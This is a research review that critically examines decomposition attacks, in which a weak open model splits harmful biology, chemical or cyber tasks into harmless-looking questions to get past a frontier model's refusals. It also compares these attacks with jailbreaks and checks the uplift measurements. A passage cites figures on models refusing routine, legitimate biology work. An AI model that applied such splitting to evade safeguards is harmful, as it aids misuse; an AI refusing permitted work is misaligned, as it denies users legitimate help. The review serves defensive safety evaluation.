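The choice of weak model made a much larger difference, but neither size nor performance alone predicted the results well. Llama 2 13B did worse than Llama 2 7B with every partner. Jones and colleagues attribute this to refusals, and the results with Opus support that explanation. Excluding refusals, the 13B model succeeded in about 25% of cases with Opus and the 7B model in 18%. With Haiku and Sonnet, the 13B model still did worse when refusals were excluded. However, it answered fewer than 50 cases with each partner, so these differences may be due to chance.

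Mistral 7B and Mixtral were nearly equal at writing flawed code alone. When paired with Opus, Mistral 7B did much better than Mixtral on code (49.7% to 31.3%) but much worse on scripts (5.4% to 21.5%). Refusals can't explain this contrast, because neither model refused. Llama 2 70B, which almost never succeeded at writing flawed code alone, did better than Mixtral once it had a frontier model's program to alter. Changing a finished program without breaking it may be a different skill from learning from worked examples, and a single-prompt test measures neither directly. Russinovich and colleagues, who let the open model decide what to ask as it worked, also found that neither the open model's size nor its solo score fully predicted its gain.

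Even if the scaling claim is right, it concerns how often a pair succeeds, not how much uplift the frontier model provides. As open models improve, a pair may succeed more often while the frontier model contributes less, because the open model needs less help. If the open model could do the whole task alone, the pair would be very successful, but the frontier model would provide no uplift.

### The missing comparison with jailbreaks

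An attacker in 2024 could also have jailbroken Claude and had it do the whole task, but the experiments barely test this. The prompts for code and scripts included mild versions of two known jailbreaks, with little success, and Jones and colleagues did not try stronger ones. In the 2025 version of their paper, they call the possibility that stronger jailbreaks would beat their pairs "largely irrelevant". They argue that the experiments hold the attacker's skill fixed, and that at this level of skill a pair does more than a single model. Human attackers also have limited skill, so combining models could remain useful to them even if jailbreaking became difficult or impossible.

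This answers the objection if the question is whether two models that each fail alone can succeed together, but it leaves open how much a pair adds to what attackers could already do. Someone with a working jailbreak for Opus would already have had a model able and willing to do the whole task, and might have gained nothing from Llama 2.

Brown and colleagues compared splitting with four jailbreaks, a comparison that had been missing, and allowed each method twelve calls to the frontier model per question. Splitting did far better than any of the jailbreaks against GPT-5, which refused nearly every question when asked directly. But the jailbreaks did better against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions without any attack.

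## Measuring what the frontier model adds

An attacker who gets a harmful result with a frontier model's help might have got it anyway. To measure the difference, Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift for a set of harmful tasks T as

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

The uplift is r_attack − r_weak, where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the frontier model, using the method being tested, and r_weak is the share the weak open model completes when the attacker simply asks it. If the weak model completes 25% of the tasks and the attacker completes 45% with the frontier model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

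In January 2025 someone detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT several questions. Brown and colleagues cite this as a real case of task splitting, because the attacker asked about separate details rather than how to build a bomb. But one of the questions was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which anyone can look up. The case suggests attackers ask for help in pieces, but it is weak evidence of uplift.

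The formula is narrower than the general idea of uplift because it compares the attack only with a weak model that answers in one go. Kaunismaa and colleagues, by contrast, also check how much an open model gains from textbooks. The formula doesn't count time saved either. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who already has a model's exact weights might still benefit from the developer's faster hardware, but the formula would capture this only if the extra speed led to more completed tasks.

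### Why most benchmarks cannot show uplift

Many safety benchmarks are too easy. Brown and colleagues tested models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime sections of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and most scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. If a weak model already completes 80% of the tasks, the uplift from a frontier model cannot exceed 20 percentage points.

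Harder benchmarks tend to have the opposite problem, because frontier models answer their questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the dataset that Glukhov and colleagues used to measure leakage. An attacker does not need to split such questions, and splitting them even lowered the score, probably because the weak model loses information when it divides a question and combines the answers.

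Brown and colleagues therefore wanted tasks that met three criteria:

- Weak models do no better than random guessing.
- Frontier models with safeguards refuse.
- Capable models that do not refuse can find the answer.

The researchers looked through difficult academic questions and standard jailbreak requests but found none that were both hard enough and reliably refused, so they generated their own.

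### From 4,800 candidates to 50 questions

The result is Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), named after stateful monitoring, which the researchers also tested with it. They gave multiple-choice questions from WMDP to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a leading commercial model at the time, and asked it to write harder and more dangerous ones on similar subjects. It wrote thousands, and three filters then reduced the pool.

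| Step | Questions left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 | |
| DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 agree on the answer | 4,042 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 | 30% |
| Weak models are wrong in at least 4 of 5 runs | 50 | 4% |

The weak models were Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B. All 50 surviving questions are about biology. An appendix to the paper gives a different count, in which 57 of 7,500 candidates over three rounds survived and the researchers then removed seven near-duplicates. On either count, at most about 1% of the candidates survived.

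The last filter removed by far the largest share. It discarded 96% of the questions that Claude refused, because the weak models got them right too often. Random guessing can't explain a share that high. A model that guessed among four options would be right at least twice in five runs on 37% of questions, and at least one of two such models would do so on 60%. The weak models must have been able to work out many of the answers, so a frontier model had little to add on most of the refused questions.

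BSD therefore measures uplift on the small part of the pool where the most uplift was possible. This is reasonable if the hardest questions also matter most for real harm. But a 20-point uplift on BSD does not mean that a frontier model adds 20 points across harmful biology questions in general.

### Splitting against jailbreaks

Brown and colleagues ran each attack five times, within the budget of twelve calls per question. Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model, split the questions and chose the final options. It also wrote the prompts for two of the four jailbreaking methods, which keeps the attacker's skill roughly equal in those comparisons. In another version of the attack, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to split questions better, using only harmless examples.

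The table gives the percentage of BSD biology questions that each method got right. The last column is the score with the trained splitter minus 25 points, the score expected from guessing among four options.

| Frontier model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting | Trained splitter | Trained splitter minus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 25.6 |
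| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 40.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 56.2 |

Ordinary splitting beat the best jailbreak only on GPT-5. The trained splitter clearly beat the best jailbreak on o3, roughly matched it on GPT-4o and the two Claude models, and still did worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

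Brown and colleagues conclude that splitting has its largest advantage over other methods against the safest models. The GPT-5 results support this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost as consistently, and one jailbreak worked as well against it as the trained splitter did. The claim therefore depends heavily on GPT-5, which is at least a good test case because it wasn't used to choose the questions. The Claude models' low direct scores are partly due to the filter, which kept only questions that Claude refused.

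Small differences in the table mean little. With 50 questions, each is worth two points, and chance in which questions remained in the set could shift a score near 50% by as much as seven points. The paper's margins of error are mostly two or three points, too narrow to account for this variation. The paper also states that o3 refused over 90% of the questions, which is incompatible with its direct score of 31.3% unless the two figures come from different runs.

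The uplift in the last column is largest for the models that complied most readily with direct requests. With o3-mini, for example, an attacker could get 77.7% by asking directly, so nearly all of the 56.2 points come from the model's readiness to comply. High uplift shows that a frontier model is useful to an attacker, but not that splitting the task made it useful.

Attackers can also combine splitting with jailbreaking. On an easier set of 126 questions, with a small Llama model in place of the frontier model, splitting alone scored 84%. Jailbreaking the sub-questions as well raised the score to 87%.

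### How many sub-questions get answered

Splitting a task works only to the extent that the frontier model answers the sub-questions. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, but each answered only a few per cent of the original questions. Brown and colleagues report that an attack's success closely tracks the share of sub-questions answered. Both models still refused more than half of the sub-questions, so Qwen2.5-7B often failed to write ones that passed as harmless.

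Later models may refuse less. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an open model with its refusals removed to split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutrally worded questions. GPT-5.2 refused only 1.8% of these questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, and the partial refusals often still contained enough information for the open model to use. The two experiments used different questions and splitters, so the difference in refusal rates does not show that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards.

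Stricter refusals would reduce an attacker's success, but they would also block more legitimate work by ordinary users. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, which refused between 7% and 74% of routine biology tasks. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as tasks with a concealed hazard.

To test whether the frontier model's answers were responsible for the gain, Brown and colleagues paired Mixtral 8x22B with GPT-4.1 and varied the number of sub-questions. Accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions when GPT-4.1 answered them, but not when Mixtral answered its own. This is good evidence that the frontier model contributed, although GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it had also helped to set the answer key.

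### Guessing changes the size of the gain

By Brown and colleagues' definition, the uplift from splitting with GPT-5 is about 20 points, or 26 with the trained splitter. They describe the weak model's own score as near random guessing, and an attacker with no model could expect 25% by guessing. The gain from GPT-5's direct score of 1.3% to 45.3% is larger, at 44 points, but the direct score is below 25% only because a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

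The gain is smaller against Jones and colleagues' second baseline, in which the weak model answers every part itself. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27.6% and 33.2% this way, depending on the number of parts, so GPT-5 adds 12 to 18 points. The trained splitter did no better than the ordinary one when Qwen2.5-7B answered the parts, so its benefit depends on having a stronger model answer them.

A standard correction for guessing assumes that the attacker either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random. A score p then corresponds to knowing (p − 0.25) / 0.75 of the answers. Under this assumption, GPT-5 raised the share of answers that the attacker knew from 11% (the weak model's best score of 33.2%) to 27% (a score of 45.3%).

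Guessing also affects the comparison with jailbreaks. In a decomposition attack, the weak model always picks an option at the end, even if the frontier model refused every sub-question. A jailbreak scores zero on any question the frontier model refuses, although a real attacker could guess there too. If all the misses in the best jailbreak against GPT-5 were refusals, guessing on them would raise its score from 18.7% to about 39%, only six points (three questions) behind ordinary splitting. The 39% figure is an upper limit, because some misses were presumably wrong answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same adjustment could put the best jailbreak well ahead of splitting.

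In a separate test of biology agents, LatchBio leaves refusals out of the main score, on the grounds that a model can show ability only on questions it attempts. A test of misuse should count refusals because they obstruct the attacker, but its scoring should let the attacker fall back on the best remaining option.

### Questions chosen because weak models failed

Selecting questions that a weak model failed can make the model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model guesses at random, with a 25% chance of being right, and researchers keep only the questions it gets wrong in at least four of five runs. On those questions, its average accuracy will be 12.5% in the filtering runs but 25% in new runs. Estimating r_weak from the filtering runs would therefore add 12.5 percentage points of false uplift. Brown and colleagues report a near-random score, which suggests that they avoided this mistake.

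A mistaken answer key is harder to rule out. Nobody looked up the right answers; a question passed if three capable models agreed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. The difficulty filter makes this worse, because it counts a weak model as wrong when the model gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question. If 1% of the 1,227 refused questions had a wrong key, all 12 of them could end up among the final 50, and the attacker would get credit for repeating the frontier model's mistake.

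Some evidence suggests that the questions do test biology. Across ten models that rarely refuse, BSD scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as general biology ability did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). For WMDP's biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11. The high correlation for BSD makes a largely random answer key unlikely, but mistakes that strong models share would also raise it. Experts could settle the question by checking 50 of the questions. According to the code page for *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, the questions are available only to researchers who apply for access. This is sensible for dangerous material, but it means that few outsiders can check them.

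Multiple-choice questions can also contain clues to their answers. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, which GPT-4.1 used as its starting material. A model with two billion parameters could answer some of them from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed questions with such shortcuts, leaving a more robust set of 868. BSD's difficulty filter probably removed many of the crude shortcuts too, since the weak models could have used them.

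Showing a model only the options would help to find any remaining shortcuts. *BenchMarker* (2026) counts success on the options alone as a shortcut only if the model could not also reconstruct the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) supports this caution, because models sometimes used real knowledge to infer the missing question.

### What a correct option says about harm

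In BSD, the weak model sees the four answer options before it writes its sub-questions, so it can ask the frontier model about each one and eliminate those that don't fit. A real attacker usually has no list that is certain to contain the right answer, and finding the candidates may be most of the work. The scores may therefore overstate how well a weak model can direct a frontier model when the problem is open-ended.

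Other question formats can reduce this problem. If any combination of four options might be correct, there are 15 possible answers, and a random guess is right less than 7% of the time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which measures how much language models help people without biology training, uses three benchmarks of this kind. The study also includes short written answers and longer computer-based tasks.

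Liao and colleagues removed the options. Their open model combined the five answers into a free-text response to the harmful goal, and four language models judged which of two responses would give more practical help. Only the model that answered the sub-questions varied. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using a larger model often led to the response judged more helpful. This is better evidence than the 2024 experiments gave that stronger answering models make the attack more effective. However, these comparisons show only which response looks better, and both might fail in practice.

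The gain also varies by subject. Brown and colleagues used the same method to create 15 cybersecurity questions and found a smaller uplift, partly because the frontier models refused fewer of them in the first place. With only 15 questions, each one changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can serve as an inexpensive but imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise. Testing real novices takes far more effort. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Novices attempted five practical tasks; some novices had language models and others had only the internet. This design measures how much the models add to what people can already find online, and it includes the manual work that a multiple-choice test leaves out.

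## How much the open model's own ability matters

On the multiple-choice questions that Brown and colleagues built, the weak model only had to write sub-questions and pick one of four options. Breaking into a computer system takes many interdependent steps, and the attacker has to keep track of what has worked and combine the results. In a two-model attack, the open model has to do this work, because the frontier model would refuse a request that revealed the goal. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft measured in September 2026 how well different open models do it. In their experiments, the open model is the orchestrator, and the frontier model is a consultant with no access to the system under attack.

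### Four settings

The researchers compared four settings:

- The frontier model, as its developer offers it, gets the whole task.
- The frontier model gets the whole task with an added instruction to refuse offensive security work.
- The open model gets the task and a set of software tools, but no consultant.
- The open model gets the same tools and can also consult the frontier model, which still has the added instruction.

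The researchers used a task to test consultation only if the frontier model solved it as offered but refused it under the added instruction, and the open model failed it with tools alone. Solvers had up to three attempts at each task and needed only one success. The researchers then ran the open model with a consultant on the tasks that met all three conditions and counted how many it recovered, meaning solved with help.

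The tasks came from two security benchmarks, with 43 usable tasks from each. CyBench consists of capture-the-flag competition challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. BountyBench uses real flaws in published software, and a solution must exploit the flaw in the old version but fail after the official fix. Software checks the results in both benchmarks.

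GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as consultants. The four orchestrators were open models of 12 to 31 billion parameters with their refusals removed. As offered, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the CyBench tasks and 23 of the BountyBench tasks. The third column below shows how many of these tasks each open model solved with tools alone, calculated from the number it failed.

| Benchmark | Open model | Solved alone, of GPT-5.5's tasks | Recovered with GPT-5.5 | Recovered with Opus 4.8 |
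|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Gemma-4-31B | 18 of 32 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| CyBench | Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 32 | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 |
| CyBench | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 11 of 32 | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 |
| CyBench | Gemma-4-12B | 11 of 32 | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 |
| BountyBench | Gemma-4-31B | 14 of 23 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| BountyBench | Qwen3.6-27B | 14 of 23 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| BountyBench | Gemma-4-12B | 8 of 23 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
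| BountyBench | Muse-Glimmer-30B | 1 of 23 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

The two right-hand columns are not a fair comparison of the consultants, because Opus 4.8 solved fewer tasks as offered, so the set left to recover was different. On the eight CyBench tasks that Gemma-4-31B could attempt with either consultant, it solved five with GPT-5.5 and seven with Opus 4.8. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved the same six tasks with both. The choice of open model mattered more than the choice of consultant.

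### Two effects of a better open model

A better open model needs help with fewer tasks, and it turns more of the help it gets into success. Let s be the share of the frontier model's tasks that the open model solves alone, and c the share of the remaining tasks that it solves with help. Then

pair's success = s + (1 − s) × c,

and the gain from consultation is (1 − s) × c.

On CyBench with GPT-5.5, Gemma-4-31B solves 18 of the 32 tasks alone (s = 18/32) and 8 of the remaining 14 with consultation (c = 8/14), for a total of 26. Gemma-4-12B solves 11 alone (s = 11/32) and 2 of the remaining 21 with consultation (c = 2/21), for a total of 13. The larger model solves 13 more tasks, seven because it can do more alone and six because it makes better use of help.

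The gain shrinks as s rises, because fewer tasks remain on which a consultant could make a difference, and grows as c rises. Between the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 31-billion-parameter one, the effect of the higher c far outweighed that of the higher s, and the gain rose from 6 to 25 points. The gain must eventually fall if open models keep improving while the tasks stay the same, but four models are too few to show where it peaks.

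Working alone, Gemma-4-12B also failed every task on which Gemma-4-31B needed help. With GPT-5.5, the larger model recovered 8 of 14 such tasks on CyBench and 3 of 9 on BountyBench. With Opus 4.8, it recovered 7 of 9 on CyBench and 2 of 3 on BountyBench. The smaller model recovered none of them with either frontier model. It recovered only tasks that Gemma-4-31B had solved alone.

With either consultant, on either benchmark, Gemma-4-12B with help solved fewer tasks than the larger Gemma-4-31B without it. On CyBench, Gemma-4-12B solved 13 tasks with help from GPT-5.5, while Gemma-4-31B solved 18 alone. An attacker who has Gemma-4-12B and suitable hardware would do better to download Gemma-4-31B than to consult GPT-5.5, so the frontier model gives this attacker no uplift on these tasks.

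### What solo scores miss

An open model's solo performance does not fully predict how well it uses help. On CyBench, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-12B each solved 11 of GPT-5.5's 32 tasks alone. With GPT-5.5's help, Muse solved 6 of the remaining 21 and Gemma solved 2. On BountyBench, Gemma did better with help, solving 2 of its remaining 15 tasks while Muse solved none of its remaining 22. Muse had solved only one of the 23 BountyBench tasks alone, so it may have been too weak at this kind of work for any advice to help.

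Russinovich and colleagues put more weight on a comparison between Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Each model solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone, but with GPT-5.5, Gemma recovered 3 of 9 and Qwen 0 of 9. The researchers conclude that models with equal solo scores may not be equally able to use a consultant. This is plausible, but the result barely supports it. Eight of the nine tasks were the same for both models, and Gemma did better on three of those eight and Qwen on none. If the models were equally good at using a consultant, three differences would all favour the same model a quarter of the time. With Opus 4.8, the models had three tasks in common, of which Gemma recovered two and Qwen one.

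Records from one BountyBench task are more informative about the cause. Gemma-4-31B solved the task with each consultant after three questions, testing what it had received before asking for more. Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model of nearly the same size, failed all six attempts. In its three attempts with Opus 4.8, it asked 18, 21 and 27 questions. The consultant refused 19 times, but refusals were only part of the problem. Muse also kept asking the consultant to read files that only Muse could open, and kept asking about facts Muse already had. The case shows that a model can fail even with plenty of help, but it does not show what makes a good orchestrator, because the two models differ in training as well as in size.

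Could a better consultant make up for a poor orchestrator? A theorem by Liao and colleagues suggests that it could do so only in part, although they proved it to make a different point, namely that better answering models can carry risk over from their training data. Suppose an attacker asks k harmless-looking questions and combines the answers by a fixed procedure C. Let R be the probability that the combination is harmful when a given model answers, and R* the same probability when the answers come from the ideal distribution that the model's training approximates. Let Δ be the model's average excess loss per answer, a measure in nats of how far it falls short of that ideal. Then

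|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

As the answering model improves, Δ shrinks and R moves towards R*. But R* depends on C. If the open model combines answers badly, R* is low, and a better answering model only moves R closer to that low value.

The theorem gives no usable numbers. With five questions, the right-hand side is below 1 only if Δ is below 0.4 nats for a whole answer, and an answer of several hundred words could easily exceed that. The theorem also assumes the questions are fixed in advance. An orchestrator like Gemma-4-31B chooses its next question after testing the last answer, so its ability affects the questions as well as the final assembly.

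How often a consultant model refuses matters as well as its ability. When Liao and colleagues varied only the consultant, DeepSeek-Chat refused 11.1% of the sub-questions outright, far more than GPT-5.2, and the judges rated the responses built on its answers as less useful.

### Tools and consultation in the biology scores

Russinovich and colleagues also tested Gemma-4-31B on harmful biology requests. No software can check these answers, so a language model scored them from 0 to 100 using a domain expert's marking schemes. Gemma averaged 62.3 when it answered directly, 75.3 with the tools, and 83.1 with the tools and a consultant.

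Tools account for 13.0 points of the full 20.8-point rise, and consultation accounts for the other 7.8. Without the tools-only setting, the frontier model would have appeared to contribute all 20.8 points, nearly three times its actual share. Comparing the pair's score with the frontier model's own direct score is even less useful. GPT-5.5 scored about zero because it refused, so the pair appears to gain 83 points, but Gemma could reach 62.3 of those without help.

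The 7.8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Each average covers 200 answers to 40 prompts, and even if each prompt counted as a single observation, the difference would be about three times its standard error. Gains were smallest where the requests revealed their purpose and were blocked.

Gemma received context from the marking scheme in the tools-only and consultation settings, but not when it answered directly. Part of the 13.0 points may therefore come from tailoring its answers to the scheme. This does not directly inflate the 7.8 points, because both settings had the same context. But knowing what earned marks may have helped Gemma decide what to ask, and a real attacker would have no marking scheme to work from.

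Grok-4.3 was both the judge and one of the two consultants. If it favoured its own writing, answers that drew on its help should have scored higher. The average was 83.1 with either consultant, so a large bias of this kind is unlikely, unless GPT-5.5's help was better and the bias offset the difference. The matching averages cannot rule out that the judge rewarded detail for its own sake, since that would benefit both consultants equally. Russinovich and colleagues warn that a higher score need not mean a greater ability to do anything in the real world.

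### Refusals that the researchers added

The security results have a different weakness. GPT-5.5 solved all 32 CyBench tasks when given them normally, and began to refuse only when the researchers added their instruction. Splitting the tasks with Gemma-4-31B solved 26 of them, so an attacker with an ordinary account would have done better to ask GPT-5.5 directly.

Russinovich and colleagues say they used the instruction to create a gap between what the model can do and what it will do, so that they could measure how much of the gap splitting closes. They add that the instruction makes their estimate conservative, because the consultant followed it on every question, in addition to the developer's own safeguards. This is a good answer if the claim is that splitting can get around a rule that a frontier model otherwise obeys. It doesn't show how well splitting would work against a developer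 that had trained its model and set its filters to withhold such tasks. The researchers accept that their instruction is no substitute for testing each developer's safeguards.

In the biology tests, GPT-5.5 refused on its own, scoring about zero with or without the added instruction. Grok-4.3 scored 26.0 without the instruction and 5.4 with it. A language model graded the biology answers, while the security tests used objective grading but artificial refusals.

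DecompBench, the 253-task benchmark described in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, has both real refusals and mostly objective grading. Its tasks are crimes inside a simulated company, such as stealing data or falsifying accounts. The models ran as agents that could operate the company's software themselves, and they kept their default safety settings. About three quarters of the outcome checks follow fixed rules, and a language model made or assisted with the rest. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. A split task counts as refused if the agent refused any part of it.

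| Agent | Weights | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
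| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Open | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Every agent completed many more tasks when the tasks were split. The open model's own ability did not affect these figures, because GPT-4o, a closed model, did the splitting and each agent then carried out all the parts. The researchers tested a weak, unguarded model, Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, but only on whole tasks. It refused none of the 253 tasks and completed none. Because the researchers did not give it the split tasks, it is unclear whether it failed at planning, at carrying out the steps, or at both.

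The open agents in the table are a baseline for how much the closed ones add when the split is the same. GPT-5-mini completed 36 percentage points more of the split tasks than Qwen3-Coder-30B, and 15 points more than GLM-5.3, a much larger open model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the strongest closed models in the test, completed fewer than GLM-5.3, though for GPT-5.6 Sol the difference could be chance. An attacker able to run GLM-5.3 would have gained nothing from using either of them in this test.

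GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more of the split tasks than the other models, but refusals accompanied at most a third of any agent's failures. More often, the agents attempted the task and made a mistake. After reading the records, the researchers attribute these two models' poor results to overthinking. The strongest frontier model is therefore not always the most useful to an attacker.

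### Tasks chosen after three failures

The largest doubt about the CyBench and BountyBench results is whether luck explains them, because the researchers, like Brown and colleagues, selected tasks that the weaker model had failed. Suppose an open model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try. It will fail three times in a row with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and the task will then count as one that it cannot do alone. But in three more unaided tries, it would have a 49% chance of solving the task at least once. If the model has a consultant on those three tries, a success it could have had alone will be attributed to the consultant.

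The remedy is to give the open model three more tries at the same tasks without a consultant and compare the results. Russinovich and colleagues report no such rerun. They acknowledge that choosing tasks the open model had failed rules out the usual statistical test, and they call these results primarily descriptive.

Without a control in which Gemma-4-31B gets extra tries but no help, the results don't show how much the consultant contributed. Gemma solved 18 of GPT-5.5's 32 CyBench tasks (56%) in its first three tries. With a consultant, it then solved 8 of the other 14 (57%) in up to three more. If every task had been equally hard for Gemma, with a chance of about 24% per try, it would also have solved about eight in three more tries without help.

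Some tasks are far harder than others, and those left after three failures tend to be the hard ones. A retry can still succeed by luck, and experiments on ordinary programming give an idea of how often. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, collected 181 failed attempts by a small OpenAI model to repair real faults in Python programs. A plain retry, with no new information, fixed 54 of them (30%). The researchers also retried each failure with four different kinds of notes on what had gone wrong. The most successful kind fixed 72 (40%), but this improvement of ten percentage points over the plain retry was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

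Ye's team also found that 63 of the 181 failures stayed unfixed in all five retries, while 17 were fixed every time. Among tasks that have already failed three times, a larger share should be ones that retrying won't fix, so the team's 30% is probably too high a rate for CyBench.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) allows a closer estimate. It reports 60,000 runs of programming agents. One agent, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try and 52.9% within five, so four more tries solved 28% of the tasks it had failed at first. Results still varied when the models picked their most likely output at every step. If the chances of success across tasks follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the 34.4% and 52.9% figures imply that about 14% of tasks that failed three times would succeed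 within three more tries.

At that rate, luck would account for about two of the eight tasks that Gemma-4-31B recovered with GPT-5.5, and consultation for the other six. Luck would also produce about three recoveries among Gemma-4-12B's 21 tasks, but the model recovered only two. This estimate is rough because the 14% comes from another model and another kind of task. Still, it suggests that GPT-5.5 helped the larger Gemma on CyBench, and that there is no good evidence that it helped the smaller one. On BountyBench, Gemma-4-31B recovered 3 of 9 tasks, too few to distinguish from luck with any confidence.

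Luck also complicates the comparison between open models. A model that nearly solved a task is more likely to succeed on another try than one that was nowhere close. Gemma-4-31B did better alone, so its failures probably included more near misses. Some of its higher recovery rate may therefore come from having another try at those tasks, not from using help better.

A rerun would not settle everything, because a consultant provides more than knowledge. It considers a narrow question afresh, and in these experiments it could also do calculations that did not count towards the orchestrator's limit on turns. A second copy of Gemma would provide both benefits without GPT-5.5's ability. Jones and colleagues' second baseline was of this kind, but the Microsoft study's four settings include no such comparison.

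Research on saving money offers better evidence that consultation can work. Some developers have a cheap model do most of a job and call on an expensive one for occasional advice. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, tested this arrangement on harmless tasks with two of Google's Gemini models. They scored the pair on all the test tasks instead of only those that the cheap model had failed, so selection after failure cannot inflate the result. They then calculated how much of the gap between the models the advice had closed:

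share of gap closed = (pair − cheap model alone) / (expensive model alone − cheap model alone).

On a set of software repairs, the cheap model solved 18% alone, the expensive model solved 62%, and the cheap model with the expensive one's advice solved 48%, so the advice closed 68% of the gap. On two other sets of tasks, it closed 44% and 81%. Sowietzki and colleagues used a separate program to decide when to ask for advice, because language models are poor at noticing their own mistakes. They treat the cheap model's use of the advice as a separate problem, which their program does not address.

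These shares probably overstate what an attacker could expect from the same two models. The adviser in these tests received the full task and a record of the work so far, so it could point out problems that the cheap model had missed. An attacker would have to hide the goal from the adviser, which could then only answer the questions the open model sent it.

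## Training an open model on a frontier model's harmless answers

In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues tested a variant in which an open model gets all of a frontier model's help before starting a harmful task, instead of consulting it during the task. They trained open models on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions in a field related to the harmful task. The open models then attempted the task alone. The researchers started with versions of these models that never refuse, so the training only had to make them more capable.

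### What the provider can no longer interrupt

Closing the attacker's account can stop a decomposition attack partway, but it has no effect on a model that has already been trained. The attacker may have collected the answers months earlier, and can share the trained model with people who never had an account with the provider.

This misuse is also harder for the provider to recognise. The questions in a decomposition attack are parts of one plan, so someone who saw them together might work out the goal. Each training question is harmless on its own, and together they don't form a plan, since none includes the harmful task.

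Building a training set takes thousands of answers from the frontier model, which leaves more traffic to notice than Brown and colleagues' splitting attack, with its maximum of twelve calls per question. The trained model also can't get help from the frontier model when it fails at a step.

### Performance gap recovered

Kaunismaa and colleagues measure the effect of training with the ratio that Sowietzki and colleagues used for advice, under the name performance gap recovered:

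performance gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W),

where W is the open model's score before training, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of a strong model with no safeguards in the way. Suppose the open model scores 1 before training and 3 afterwards, and the strong model scores 5. The training has then recovered (3 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 50%, of the gap.

The ratio depends on which strong model is used for comparison. If a newer model scores 7, the same trained open model has recovered only (3 − 1) / (7 − 1), or 33%, although its ability has not changed. The ratio can exceed 100% if the trained model outperforms the strong one. A high value means that the open model has come close to a particular frontier model, which may not be capable enough to be dangerous.

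### Results on eight chemical-weapons tasks

The researchers used eight chemical-weapons tasks from earlier work at Anthropic, where a team had built filters to block these requests. The ceiling was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had jailbroken so it would attempt the tasks. The table gives the average share of the gap recovered, as scored by a language model that compared answers.

| Open model | Source of the answers | Training data | Gap recovered (%) |
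|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, related field | 38.8 |
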